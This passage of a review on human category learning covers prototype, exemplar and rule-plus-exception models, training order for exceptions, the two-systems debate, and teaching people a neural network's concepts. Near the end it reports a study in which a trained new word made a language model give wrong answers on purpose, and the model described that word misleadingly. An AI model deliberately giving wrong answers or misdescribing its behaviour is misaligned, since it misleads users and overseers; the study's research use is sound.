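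where G is the proportion of trials on which the student guesses, and the matches are with the prototype of the word's own category. The exemplar model also allows for guessing, and gives each letter position its own similarity value,

sₖ = e^(−c·wₖ).

A higher c makes every mismatch matter more, so the student confuses the words less. The best-fitting value of c rose steadily during training.

The nonlinear version of the longer experiment had two exceptional words. Over its first 168 trials, the prototype model fit the students' answers better than the exemplar model did, with squared errors that summed to 0.47 on average, against 0.56. Over the last 168 trials, the exemplar model fit much better, at 0.30 against 0.65 for the prototype model. Students learned the exceptions only after more than 200 trials. Until then, they put the exceptional words in the wrong category about as consistently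 as they put the ordinary words in the right one, although the computer corrected them every time.

Differences in fit this small might mean little, so Smith and Minda simulated 500 learners who used prototypes and 500 who used exemplars. The prototype model fit the simulated prototype users better by 0.07, about the same as its early advantage in the students' data. However, the early advantage was not significant in the linear version of the longer experiment, which had no exceptional words.

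The prototype model had no early advantage when students learned two small categories of four words each. By the end, in the nonlinear version, the exemplar model had an error of 0.13 and the prototype model 0.73. These categories were also less distinct from each other than the larger ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the change was due to size.

Exemplar theorists don't accept that such results require a second kind of memory. Nosofsky and Johansen argue in *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization* that a single exemplar model can explain many of the patterns that other researchers describe as prototype-based or rule-based. Smith and Minda tested several versions of the exemplar model on their first experiment, and all did worse than the prototype model early in training. Those versions were therefore wrong about the early trials,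 but this doesn't establish that the students had stored a prototype.

### As easy to memorise as to sort

In 2003, psychologists at Arizona State University tested whether the categories in the 5-4 structure help people learn. Some participants sorted the nine objects into two groups, while others learned a different number for each object. Guessing is easier with two possible answers than with nine, so the experimenters calculated what each group would score by memorisation and guessing alone. For example, someone who has memorised five objects will, on average, guess the correct number for one of the other four, or the correct group for two of them. That gives 67% on the number task and 78% on the sorting task. If people sort better than their scores on the number task predict, the similarities within each category must be helping them.

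With geometric shapes, people who sorted the 5-4 categories did only 1.6 percentage points better than expected from memorising the items, and the difference could be chance. With drawings of bugs, they did 0.2 points worse than expected, even after the experimenters excluded people who learned nothing. When a single feature defined the categories, people did 28 points better than expected with shapes and 24 points better with bugs. The bugs that people found hard to name were also mostly the ones that others found hard to sort. The 5-4 categories thus seem to have given most people little to learn beyond the correct answer for each of the nine items.

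The result's bearing on the dispute depends on whether memorising and sorting are the same process. Exemplar theorists hold that they are, so the result doesn't surprise them. Prototype theorists can reply that a task people solve by memorising nine answers doesn't test how they learn categories.

Smith and Minda had already taken the second view in a 2000 review of 30 sets of results from the 5-4 structure. They found that a prototype model could account for the data if it also included memory for individual objects. Nosofsky (2000) objected in *Exemplar representation without generalization?* that many of the 30 experiments could not distinguish the models, often because changes to the procedure meant they no longer tested the 5-4 structure. Nosofsky also found the added memory implausible because a remembered object helps someone recognise that same object but not classify a similar one.

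Comparing sorting with naming would be a useful check on a machine-learned concept. An experimenter could ask one group to sort a small set of inputs by the concept and another to learn a separate name for each input, and correct for guessing in the same way. If sorting were no easier than naming, the concept itself would not have helped people, however accurate they became. Nobody has run this test on concepts taken from a network.

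### A rule and a list of exceptions

People may also classify exceptions correctly by memorising only the exceptions. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, built a model called RULEX in which learners form simple rules and memorise occasional exceptions. A learner in the model first looks for one feature that sorts every object correctly. If there isn't one, the learner accepts a feature that works most of the time or, failing that, tries rules that combine two features. The learner then memorises objects that the rule gets wrong, sometimes storing only some of their features. When an object appears, the learner checks it against the stored exceptions and applies the rule if none matches.

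Chance affects which features a learner tries and which exceptions they store, so two people can learn the same categories in different ways. In the 5-4 structure, colour and size each sort seven of the nine objects correctly. Someone who uses colour has to memorise the exceptions 0111 and 1100, while someone who uses size has to memorise 1101 and 0110.

The two learners will disagree about some new objects, such as 1001, which belongs in Category A by colour but in B by size. Medin and Schaffer's participants chose A for this card 59% of the time. An exemplar model explains such a figure by the card's resemblance to remembered objects in both categories. But the same average could come from a group in which some people always follow colour and others always follow size. Both rules put the prototype, 1111, in A, so rules can also explain why people classify it so well without having seen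 it before.

Individual results give some support to both explanations. In the 2003 experiment with bugs, 11 of the 48 people who learned to sort the 5-4 categories made more errors on the two exceptions to a colour-like or size-like rule than on any other object, but the other 37 did not. Smith and Minda found that rules based on one or two letters fitted their students' answers much worse than the prototype model did. Type V is a better test of whether people learn rules with exceptions, because only two of its eight objects break a one-feature rule.

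### Three training orders for Type V

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested whether the order of training affects how well people learn such exceptions. They taught a Type V category to 207 people recruited online, who had to classify eight drawings of bugs as "good" or "bad". The bugs differed in wings, body pattern and antennae. For some participants, the rule depended on the wings, and two bugs broke it.

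Everyone completed five blocks of 48 trials and learned after each answer whether it was right. For 72 people, the exceptions came late, with none in the first block and 6, 12, 18 and 24 exception trials in the next four. Another 72 had the same blocks in reverse order, so the exceptions came early. The remaining 63 had a mixed order, with 12 exception trials in every block. Each order contained 60 exception trials. Participants then sorted each bug twice without feedback.

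The researchers compared each person's answers with nine fixed strategies, such as following the rule or always answering "good", and with random guessing. For each person, they also trained a small neural network on the same sequence of trials and classified its answers the same way.

| Best-matching strategy at test | Exceptions late | Mixed order | Exceptions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: rule and exceptions | 65.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
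| People: rule only | 22.2% | 30.2% | 56.9% |
| Networks: rule and exceptions | 51.4% | 41.3% | 29.2% |
| Networks: rule only | 19.4% | 39.7% | 58.3% |

In the mixed order, people tended to learn the rule before the exceptions. In the first block they got only 44% of the exception trials right, which is below chance, as you'd expect if they were applying the rule to bugs that broke it. By the third block, 48% were following the rule alone and another 25% had learned the exceptions too. When the exceptions came late, even more people followed the rule alone at first (87.5% in the second block), but by the fifth block 71% had also learned the exceptions.

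What people had seen most recently may explain part of the difference at test. Half of the last 48 trials were exceptions in one order, and none were in another. People who saw the exceptions first may have learned some of them and then forgotten them or stopped using them.

Rubruck and colleagues checked this with the networks by giving them all the same final block. The benefit of late exceptions shrank but remained, while the harm from early exceptions disappeared. They did not repeat the check with people, so the 19.4% may reflect forgetting more than learning. Recent practice on exceptions seems less likely to explain the 65.3%, because people who had the exceptions late also did better on the ordinary bugs than people who had the mixed order.

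### Compressed dimensions

The networks had three inputs (one for each feature of the bug), a hidden layer of 32 units and a single output. Rubruck and colleagues chose the learning rate and the amount of random noise that best reproduced the human learning curves, which partly explains the general resemblance. Still, they used the same settings for all three orders, and introducing exceptions late improved accuracy on them in 34 of the 35 combinations of settings they tried. Unlike people, the networks did slightly worse on the ordinary bugs when exceptions were introduced late.

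Unlike people, the networks can be opened up to see how they represent the bugs. The researchers measured how many dimensions the hidden layer effectively used to distinguish the eight bugs, with a quantity called the *participation ratio*:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ measures how much the eight activation patterns vary along one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3 if it is spread equally over three.

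Early in training, the networks arranged all the bugs almost entirely along one direction, which corresponded to the rule. The two features that identify the exceptions had little effect on the hidden layer. Rubruck and colleagues call this *compression* and argue that it is hard to undo because a feature that produces almost no activation produces a weak learning signal. The ratio ended slightly higher when exceptions came late than in the mixed order (2.37 against 2.27), and networks with higher ratios generally did better on the exceptions (r = 0.70).

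If late exceptions help by undoing compression, they should help most when learners' representations start out more compressed. To test this, the researchers first trained 1,027 new participants on bugs of a different colour. One group learned a rule about a single feature, and the other learned an exclusive-or rule about two features, as in Type II. Everyone then learned the Type V category, with the exceptions either introduced late or mixed in.

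After practice with one feature, 41.7% of people in the mixed order had learned the rule and its exceptions by the last block, compared with 78.8% when exceptions came late. After practice with two features, the figures were 51.4% and 73.4%. The benefit of late exceptions was significantly larger for people who had first learned to rely on one feature. Matched networks showed the same pattern. Their participation ratios after the first task were 1.09 with one feature and 2.93 with two.

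The evidence for compression in people is indirect, because Rubruck and colleagues couldn't measure how participants represented the bugs and used reaction times instead. People who attend to a feature tend to slow down when it changes from one trial to the next. After practice with one feature, the participants whose reaction times showed the narrowest attention to it gained the most from late exceptions.

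One of the network results also suggests that compression can't fully explain the benefit of late exceptions. The researchers repeated the second experiment with networks whose hidden layer could not change, which prevented compression there. Prior practice no longer affected the benefit, as the theory predicts, but the benefit was larger than in the ordinary networks. Another possibility is that learners need a firm grasp of the rule before they can notice what breaks it, and then enough exceptions that ignoring them would hurt their performance. The order that worked best gave people both, and the experiments did not separate their effects.

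### Teaching the exceptions to a network's concept

All three groups in the first experiment studied the same category using the same eight bugs, but the proportion of people who had the rule and its exceptions right at the end ranged from 19% to 65%. A measure based only on structure, such as Boolean complexity, cannot explain this difference because it gives the category a single score. How hard a concept is to learn therefore depends on how it is taught as well as on its structure. If people fail to learn a network's concept from examples in random order, they might still learn it from examples in a better order.

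To try this, a researcher would need to know which inputs are the exceptions. One way to identify them is to find a simple rule, based on properties people can see, that matches the network's output on most inputs. People's training could start with inputs that follow the rule and gradually add those that break it. Nobody has tested whether this helps people learn concepts taken from a network.

The benefit may be smaller for a network's concept than it was with the bugs. Each participant saw the same two exceptions 60 times in all, and the final test contained no new bugs, so memorising the two was enough. A network's concept may have thousands of exceptions that a person will never see twice. Showing exceptions late can help with new cases only if they have something in common that people can learn to recognise.

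## Categories that fit a verbal rule and categories that do not

People who learn a rule and its exceptions can usually say what they have learned. For other categories, no rule short enough to state works nearly as well as the best way of sorting, yet people can still learn to sort the objects well. Psychologists study the difference with pairs of categories made from the same kind of object.

### Two ways to divide the same disks

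Category-learning experiments often use disks filled with stripes that vary in width and tilt. In a *rule-based* category, the best strategy is a simple logical rule on separate dimensions, such as "wide stripes" or "wide and tilted". In an *information-integration* category, the best strategy combines the dimensions before any decision and is hard to put into words.

Suppose that x is the width of a disk's stripes and y is their tilt, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A rule-based category might contain the disks with x > 50, and an information-integration category those with x > y. On a graph of width against tilt, the first category's boundary is parallel to an axis and the second's is diagonal. A computer that measured width and tilt could apply either rule equally easily, but people have no common unit for the two. They can judge whether the stripes are wide and whether they are tilted,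 but those judgements aren't enough to tell whether a disk belongs to the second category. For example, a disk with x = 70 and y = 60 belongs to it and one with x = 60 and y = 70 does not, although both have wide, tilted stripes.

Rotating the graph by 45 degrees turns one kind of boundary into the other without changing the distances between the disks. *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) points out that a standard clustering program would therefore do equally well on both. The categories are also linearly separable in both cases. Yet healthy adults learn a rule about one dimension much faster than a diagonal boundary. Each category usually contains hundreds of disks, so people can hardly memorise them, and training lasts for hundreds or thousands of trials.

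### A theory with two learning systems

In 1998 Gregory Ashby and three colleagues proposed that people learn the two kinds of category in different ways. They called their theory COVIS, for "COmpetition between Verbal and Implicit Systems".

The explicit system searches for rules. The learner selects one, such as "A if the stripes tilt upward", holds it in working memory and applies it to the next few disks. If the feedback is bad, the learner shifts attention to another rule, and has to remember which ones have failed. Learners try rules about one conspicuous dimension first and rules that combine two dimensions later, if at all. Accuracy often jumps when the learner finds the right rule.

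The procedural system gradually links regions of the graph, such as the one for wide and slightly tilted stripes, to a response, without testing rules. A correct answer triggers a release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, which strengthens the connections that were active just before. After an error, dopamine falls and those connections weaken. People are not aware of this kind of learning, so they can't report what they have learned.

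Learners start with a bias toward rules. As long as a rule works, the explicit system controls their answers, although the procedural system seems to go on learning in the background. If no rule works well, the procedural system takes over. COVIS also predicted that people could easily switch between the systems from one trial to the next, but most can't. Ashby and Valentin report that only 2 of 53 people showed any sign of switching in one experiment. In another, which gave more cues about when to switch, 51 of 123 succeeded.

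The timing of feedback is some of the main evidence for COVIS. If dopamine has to arrive while the connections are still active, even a short delay in feedback should harm procedural learning. People do learn information-integration categories best when feedback comes about half a second after the answer, and delays of 2.5 seconds or more impair learning. Delays of up to 10 seconds have no effect on rule-based learning. The striatum, the brain region where COVIS places procedural learning, shows a similar pattern. Connections there changed most when dopamine cells fired 0.6 seconds after the striatal cells, and not at all when the gap was five seconds.

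A second task that occupies working memory should have the opposite effect and mainly disrupt the search for rules. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which each object appeared with one digit on each side. After classifying the object, people had to say which side had the larger digit, sometimes in value and sometimes in printed size. The extra task impaired rule-based learning but had little effect on information-integration learning.

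Studies of other species test whether diagonal boundaries are harder for any learner. Pigeons and rats learn both kinds of category at the same rate, so the diagonal boundary can't be harder in itself. Macaques and capuchin monkeys, like people, learn the rule-based version faster. Monkeys have no language, so the advantage doesn't require words. Ashby and Valentin suggest that it may come from selective attention. If so, a single learning system could explain the animal results, because selective attention would make a one-dimensional boundary easier to learn.

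### Telling people the best strategy

COVIS also predicts that telling people the best strategy should help them learn a rule-based category, because they no longer have to search for the rule. It should not help with an information-integration category, because the procedural system doesn't use rules. This prediction matters for anyone who wants to explain a network's concept. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, tested it with 58 undergraduates.

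Each student learned one pair of categories over 600 trials, in 12 blocks of 50. The rule-based strategy was "Respond A if the lines are thick and tilted; otherwise respond B." For the information-integration categories, disks belonged in A if their lines were "more thick than tilted". Half the students heard the strategy before they began and saw a short version of it on the screen after every mistake. The other half had to learn from feedback alone.

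| Categories | Told the strategy? | Students | Correct in the last 50 trials | Used the best kind of strategy, first 100 trials | Used the best kind of strategy, last 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Yes | 14 | 82% | 8 | 13 |
| Rule-based | No | 13 | 65% | 1 | 3 |
| Information-integration | Yes | 15 | 80% | 7 | 12 |
| Information-integration | No | 16 | 80% | 7 | 14 |

Instructions raised final accuracy on the rule-based categories by about 16 percentage points but made no difference to the other pair. The students who heard the rule still needed practice, since "thick and tilted" doesn't specify how thick or how tilted the lines must be.

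A category can be easy to put into words and still hard to learn. The two groups without instructions did much better on the categories that are hard to describe (80%) than on the ones with a simple verbal rule (65%). Rosedahl and colleagues think this is because people rarely consider rules that join two conditions with "and". Only 3 of the 13 students were using such a rule by the end.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the gap between the categories was 4 units wide for the rule-based pair and 10 for the information-integration pair. Students who knew the rule still coped well with the narrow gap, though. A simple rule on one dimension also doesn't fully explain the 80%. The information-integration categories formed two parallel bands, each 50 units long and 10 wide, and a person who looked only at the width of the lines would get about 70% right.

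Larger experiments with sounds also found that categories with a verbal rule weren't easier to learn. In *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Roark and Chandrasekaran (2023) taught the same people both kinds of category, in sessions at least a week apart. Among the 86 people in the first experiment, median accuracy was 48% for the information-integration categories and 42% for the rule-based ones. Among the 93 people in the second, it was 42% for information-integration and 38% for rule-based.

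The instruction experiment was small because the COVID-19 pandemic ended data collection before Rosedahl and colleagues could test the 104 students they had planned. For the information-integration categories, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of instruction runs from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The results therefore rule out a benefit as large as the one for the rule-based categories, but not a modest one.

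The sentence that the students heard was also hard to use, though true. It gave no way to compare an amount of thickness with an amount of tilt. It was ambiguous too, because under the paper's formulas it describes Category A only if "tilted" means leaning away from the vertical. The on-screen reminder, "Width > Angle is A", would mislead anyone who measured the angle from the horizontal, as in the paper, and that person would be right only about half the time. A clearer description, perhaps with pictures of disks near the boundary, might help more.

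Rosedahl and colleagues expect instructions to be more useful outside the laboratory, where a partial rule can get beginners started. Expert radiologists assess calcium deposits in a mammogram using judgements that are hard to put into words, such as whether the deposits look unusual. But a beginner can do better than chance by recommending further tests whenever a cubic centimetre of tissue contains five or more deposits.

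### Objections to two systems

Other psychologists doubt that these results require two learning systems. A change may harm one kind of learning more than the other only because people had learned the two categories to different degrees.

In 2005 Robert Nosofsky, Roger Stanton and Safa Zaki trained people on both kinds of category and then swapped the response buttons. Accuracy fell more on the information-integration categories, as COVIS predicts for a system that links what a person sees to a particular response. Dunn, Newell and Kalish used the same data in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* (2012) to plot accuracy on one kind of category against accuracy on the other. If both depend on a single quantity, such as how much a person has learned, all the points should lie on one rising curve. Where the curve is steep, a small loss on one task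 goes with a large loss on the other. The points from after the swap lay close to the curve from training, so one learning process could explain them all.

Dunn and colleagues then ran four experiments, mainly on delayed feedback. In the first, a delay harmed only information-integration learning, and the points did not fit a single curve. During the delay, the screen showed a *mask*, an image that replaces the object. When the mask was instead a fixed pattern less similar to the objects, the difference between the two kinds of category disappeared. Under COVIS, the passing of time causes the harm, so the choice of mask should not have mattered. Perhaps the more similar mask interfered with people's memory of the object they had just seen.

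Later work also casts doubt on the memory-load result. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that the selective effect in the 2006 experiment came from including people who answered at random. When Newell, Dunn and Kalish repeated and extended the experiment in 2010, the second task did not affect the two kinds of category differently.

*The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with tones that varied in pitch and duration. Among the 92 people analyzed, those who had to remember four spoken digits while classifying each tone averaged 69% accuracy, and the others averaged 78%. The loss was about equal for both kinds of category. About a third of the people who learned the information-integration categories without the digits seemed to combine pitch and duration, but none of those with the digits did.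 COVIS predicts that a memory load should not disrupt that strategy. However, accuracy on these categories averaged only 58%, where guessing would give 50%, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have learned such a category well.

### Which strategy did people use?

To test either theory, researchers need to know how people were sorting the objects. They usually fit several boundaries to each person's answers and assume that the best-fitting one shows the person's strategy. Donkin, Newell, Nosofsky and colleagues (2014) examined how far the conclusions depend on that method in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*.

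Donkin and colleagues taught 62 students to sort lines of different lengths and tilts into four categories whose boundaries were diagonal on a graph of length against tilt. A person could also do fairly well with simple rules that put very short lines in one category, very long lines in another, and the steepest and flattest lines in the remaining two. After 400 training trials, the students classified additional lines for which the diagonal boundaries and the simple rules give different answers. The researchers then compared 27 models of each student's responses, taking into account how clearly the best model outperformed the others. By this method, 48% of the students were unequivocally using an information-integration strategy. With the usual method, which uses fewer models and no additional lines, the figure would have been 89%.

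The instruction experiment has the same problem, because its strategy counts came from a short list of models. Its accuracy figures are more reliable because they don't depend on those models.

It also affects how much weight to give to the many experiments that seem to support COVIS. In 2024 John Paul Minda and three colleagues reviewed the evidence for multiple systems, mostly from experiments that compare the two kinds of category. Edmunds, Wills and Milton dispute the review's interpretation of the results in a reply, *Structure-based dissociations provide agnostic evidence to the multiple systems debate*. According to COVIS, people begin information-integration tasks with rules, so researchers must check which system a person was using before they draw conclusions about it. The fitted boundaries can't provide that check, because the method tends to find rules in rule-based tasks and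 integration in information-integration tasks, whatever people do. This makes the evidence ambiguous, but it doesn't show that COVIS is false.

### Feedback after every six answers

Some results fit neither side. In 2014 David Smith and colleagues withheld feedback until people had classified six objects, then gave it for all six together. This harmed information-integration learning but not learning of a rule about one dimension. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky replied that the comparison was unfair, because only the information-integration task required people to use two dimensions. When they used a rule with two conditions, deferred feedback harmed learning of the rule as much as it harmed information-integration learning. But they had also changed the objects, from rectangles filled with dots to plain lines.

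*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) repeated both studies and then tested the missing combination, rectangles sorted by a rule with two conditions. The table gives accuracy over the last 100 of 600 trials.

| Experiment | Objects | Category | Feedback after every answer | Feedback after every six |
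|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rectangles of dots | Rule about size | 85% | 84% |
| 1 | Rectangles of dots | Information-integration | 82% | 71% |
| 2b | Lines | Rule about length and tilt | 82% | 74% |
| 3a | Rectangles of dots | Rule about size and density | 76% | 72% |
| 3a | Rectangles of dots | Information-integration | 84% | 70% |

With lines, deferred feedback harmed learning of the two-condition rule and the information-integration category about equally. With rectangles, it clearly harmed learning of only the information-integration category, and a repeat of that experiment gave nearly the same figures. These averages exclude people who scored below 60% at the end. In experiment 3a, they exclude 11 of the 20 people trained on the information-integration category with deferred feedback, so the harm was probably greater than the table shows.

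COVIS doesn't explain why deferred feedback would harm learning of a verbal rule about lines. The one-system account, on which deferred feedback does more harm in harder tasks, doesn't explain why the two categories of rectangles differed even though both required two dimensions. People may have sorted the rectangles by size alone when the rule had two conditions, but Edmunds and colleagues note that the rectangles should then have encouraged the same shortcut in the information-integration task.

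Immediate feedback is the safe choice for someone teaching a network's concept, whether people learn categories with one system or two. Two systems also aren't needed to explain why people fail to use the rule "more thick than tilted". They may be unable to compare thickness with tilt.

### Chick sexing

A category may have a verbal rule even if people who sort it well can't say how they do it. Commercial hatcheries employ people to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that these experts often claim to have no idea how they decide; they look at the chick's rear end and just "see" its sex.

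In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) looked for a rule for telling male chicks from female ones. Professional sexers can sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. The five they interviewed thought it took about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks and having experts check their work.

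Biederman and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the critical area in 18 photographs. The area contained a tiny bump called the bead. They noticed that the bead was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed that this was the cue.

They then asked 36 students and staff with no experience to sort the same photographs. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a page that showed where to find the bead and described the two shapes. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% when they sorted the photographs again. Accuracy fell from 59% to 54% among those who did not read the page. The five professionals scored 72%. After reading the page, the beginners also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

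This doesn't mean that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult chicks, and the professionals couldn't press on the bead to see its shape better, as they do with a live bird. Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that the beginners could have matched the professionals at work. The two groups of beginners also came from different universities, so they weren't randomly assigned. Still, the gain was large, and seeing the photographs again can't explain it.

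The page showed people where to look and gave them one contrast, round or not round, that they could already see. "Thick and tilted" likewise requires two judgements people can already make, but "more thick than tilted" requires a comparison they have no practice in making. If experts can recognise a network's concept but can't describe it, a researcher should look for a hidden cue that people can already judge before concluding that the concept can't be explained.

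### Learning a new dimension

People might also come to see a combination of features as a single property. Soto and Ashby (2019), in *Novel representations that support rule-based categorization are acquired on-the-fly*, tested this with faces blended by computer. They created one dimension by blending two unfamiliar faces in different proportions, created a second from another two faces, and then combined the dimensions. Each dimension changes many parts of the face at once, and the two are integral before training.

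In the first experiment, one group practised sorting by one dimension for three sessions and another did not. Both groups then learned to sort faces by that dimension. The final test used faces that also varied on a new dimension. People who had learned a general rule should still do well on these faces, and better than people who had only linked particular faces to responses. For comparison, other groups sorted by familiar properties. Some used only gender or only emotional expression, and one group had to combine the two.

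Soto and Ashby expected only the practised group to treat the new dimension as a rule. But the unpractised group did just as well on the new faces, and about as well as people who had sorted by gender or emotion alone. A second experiment, which swapped the response buttons, gave the same result. In a third, less than an hour of practice with a dimension gave people a substantial advantage on a later, more complex task that used it. To explain these results, Soto and Ashby propose that people can form a new dimension while learning the category.

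If the critics of COVIS are right, success on new faces and after the buttons are swapped isn't a reliable sign of rule learning. The results still show that people could use a complicated combination of facial features flexibly after little practice.

It is less clear whether people could learn to see the diagonal between width and tilt in the same way. Width and tilt are separable, so people already see them as two properties, while the blended faces had no familiar dimensions. Soto and Ashby cite a 2012 experiment with blended cars in which people learned diagonal boundaries as easily as ones parallel to the axes. A diagonal boundary therefore seems to be harder to learn only when people already separate the dimensions it crosses.

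### Directions at an angle to human dimensions

If a researcher can approximate the score of a direction in a network by visible properties, the result for two of them might be

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

with members above some cut-off t. If w₂ is close to zero, the concept is rule-based, and a sentence about x₁ should help people apply it. If both weights matter, the boundary runs at an angle to the dimensions that people perceive. There is no general reason for a network's directions to line up with human ones, just as the clustering program has no preference between the two categories of disks.

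The disk experiments suggest that people could learn such an oblique concept through practice with immediate feedback, but that an accurate description might not improve their sorting. No experiment described here tested this on a direction from a network, and work on clusters of images gives more direct evidence about what descriptions can do. A fair test would teach the same concept to two groups, one with a description and one without, and compare their accuracy on new inputs. The test should also include a well-chosen partial rule, like the one about calcium deposits, because that might help beginners even if a complete description doesn't.

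Ordinary language sometimes has a word for an oblique direction. On a graph of width against height, a diagonal line separates rectangles whose width and height add up to more than some amount from the rest, but "large rectangles" describes them fairly well. Whether a description works may therefore depend on whether people have a word for the combination and can see what it refers to.

### Coining a word for a machine's concept

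When no such word exists, someone could invent one. Hewitt and colleagues proposed doing this for machine concepts in 2025. They argue that a word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it. It can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A successful word has to be general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. They accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but think such a long description would be too cumbersome to use in conversation.

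For an oblique concept, a new word has an advantage over a description like "more thick than tilted" because people can learn the word's meaning from examples, whereas the description requires a comparison that they can't make. They still have to learn the category, though, and a name may not make that easier. *No Effect of Verbal Labels for the Shapes on Type II Categorization Tasks* describes an experiment in which some people spent two days learning names for abstract shapes. When they later learned a Type II category made from those shapes, they did no better than people who had never seen the shapes before. The names were for individual shapes, so a name for the category itself might have a different effect.

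Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested new words on language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a list for a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then adjusted the new list until requests using the word produced the desired behaviour, such as answering in one sentence. For seven simple concepts, the new words moved the model's answers an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

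The model could also describe its new words, although nobody had trained it on descriptions. The researchers tested the descriptions by putting them into the request in place of the words. The descriptions produced 83% of the difference on average, but this varied a lot. For a word that made the model use "like" very often, the word itself produced 103% of the difference and the description only 32%.

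Some descriptions worked on the model but would mislead a person. The model described one new word, which made it give wrong answers on purpose, as a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". That is a different fault from being wrong, yet the description produced 127% of the difference, more than the word itself did. For the word that meant a one-sentence answer, the model offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms *machine-only synonyms*.

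A description that passes a test on a language model may therefore still fail with people. To test a new word on people, an experimenter would have to teach it to them with examples and then ask them to sort inputs they had not seen.

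## How people sort objects when no one tells them the categories

In the experiments described so far, someone had chosen the categories in advance, and people usually learned them from feedback. A person trying to work out what a cluster of inputs from a network have in common gets no feedback. The closest experiments are on *free sorting*, in which people divide objects into whatever groups seem natural to them. They usually sort the objects by a single property, even when they could group them by overall resemblance.

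### Ten cartoon animals

Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, expected people to sort new objects into *family-resemblance* categories, in which each member has most of a set of typical features but no feature is common to all members. Many everyday categories have this structure, so if people find it natural, they should also create it when they sort.

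The first set of objects was ten cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. The four digits in the table stand for these features in that order. Animals 1111 and 0000 are the two prototypes, and each of the other eight differs from one of them in a single feature.

| Way of sorting | One group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| Family resemblance | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 |
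| Head shape | 1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 1000 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0111 |
| Legs | 1111, 1110, 1101, 0111, 0100 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 1000, 1011 |
| Markings | 1111, 1110, 1011, 0111, 0010 | 0000, 0001, 0100, 1000, 1101 |
| Tail | 1111, 1101, 1011, 0111, 0001 | 0000, 0010, 0100, 1000, 1110 |

Sorting by one property gives almost the same groups as sorting by family resemblance, except that two animals trade places. Similarity still favours family resemblance. With that sort, an animal has an average of 9.6 feature matches with the other four animals in its group and 6.4 with the five in the other group, a difference of 3.2. When one property decides, the averages are 8.8 and 7.2, a difference of only 1.6. (The paper gives 9.2 instead of 8.8, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

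This comparison counts all four properties equally. If a person gives more than a third of their attention to head shape, sorting by head shape produces the larger difference. Even a modest bias towards one property would therefore make the one-property sort better by this measure.

Students laid out the cards, divided them into two equal groups and wrote down their reasons. The experimenter told them there was no correct answer. Every student in the first experiment sorted by a single property.

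Medin and colleagues then tried to encourage family-resemblance sorting by adding properties, giving each animal its own details, telling people to use all the information, and replacing the animals with descriptions of women's personalities. The table shows how many people chose each kind of sort in the main variations.

| Materials and instructions | Family resemblance | One property | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
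| Animals with six properties | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Animals with individual details; told to use all properties | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Animals; told they formed two genetically related groups | 0 | 49 | 1 |
| Unrelated personality traits, same words repeated | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Unrelated personality traits, varied words | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Extravert and introvert traits, same words repeated | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| The same, told that half the women were extraverts | 8 | 5 | 0 |
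| Extravert and introvert traits, varied words | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Animals with bird-like features; told that half could fly | 9 | 14 | 1 |

People may have sorted by one property because some properties were more noticeable than others, which the researchers had not checked. But some people sorted by one property even when the researchers tried to make that impossible. In another experiment, each property had three values instead of two, and 41 people had to split 12 animals into two groups of six. Fourteen of them still sorted by a single property. Some put animals with short tails in one group and those with long tails in the other, then divided the medium-tailed animals by tiny accidental differences in the drawings. One person sorted the animals by how far each drawing was from the top of its card.

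Eight of the 41 people produced the family-resemblance sort, but only one of them described a strategy that fits it. Most of the other seven had started with one property and used a second to place the remaining animals. The groups people make are therefore not enough to show what concept they had in mind.

Their explanations can also be misleading. Some of the people who heard about genetically related groups also heard that half the animals lived at the top of the water and half at the bottom. They typically explained how several properties would help an animal survive where it lived, although almost all of them had sorted by just one property.

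### Knowledge that connects the features

The last three rows of the table show that people often sorted by family resemblance when they could see why the features went together. For example, someone who knows that half the animals can fly has a reason to connect feathers, a beak and a small body.

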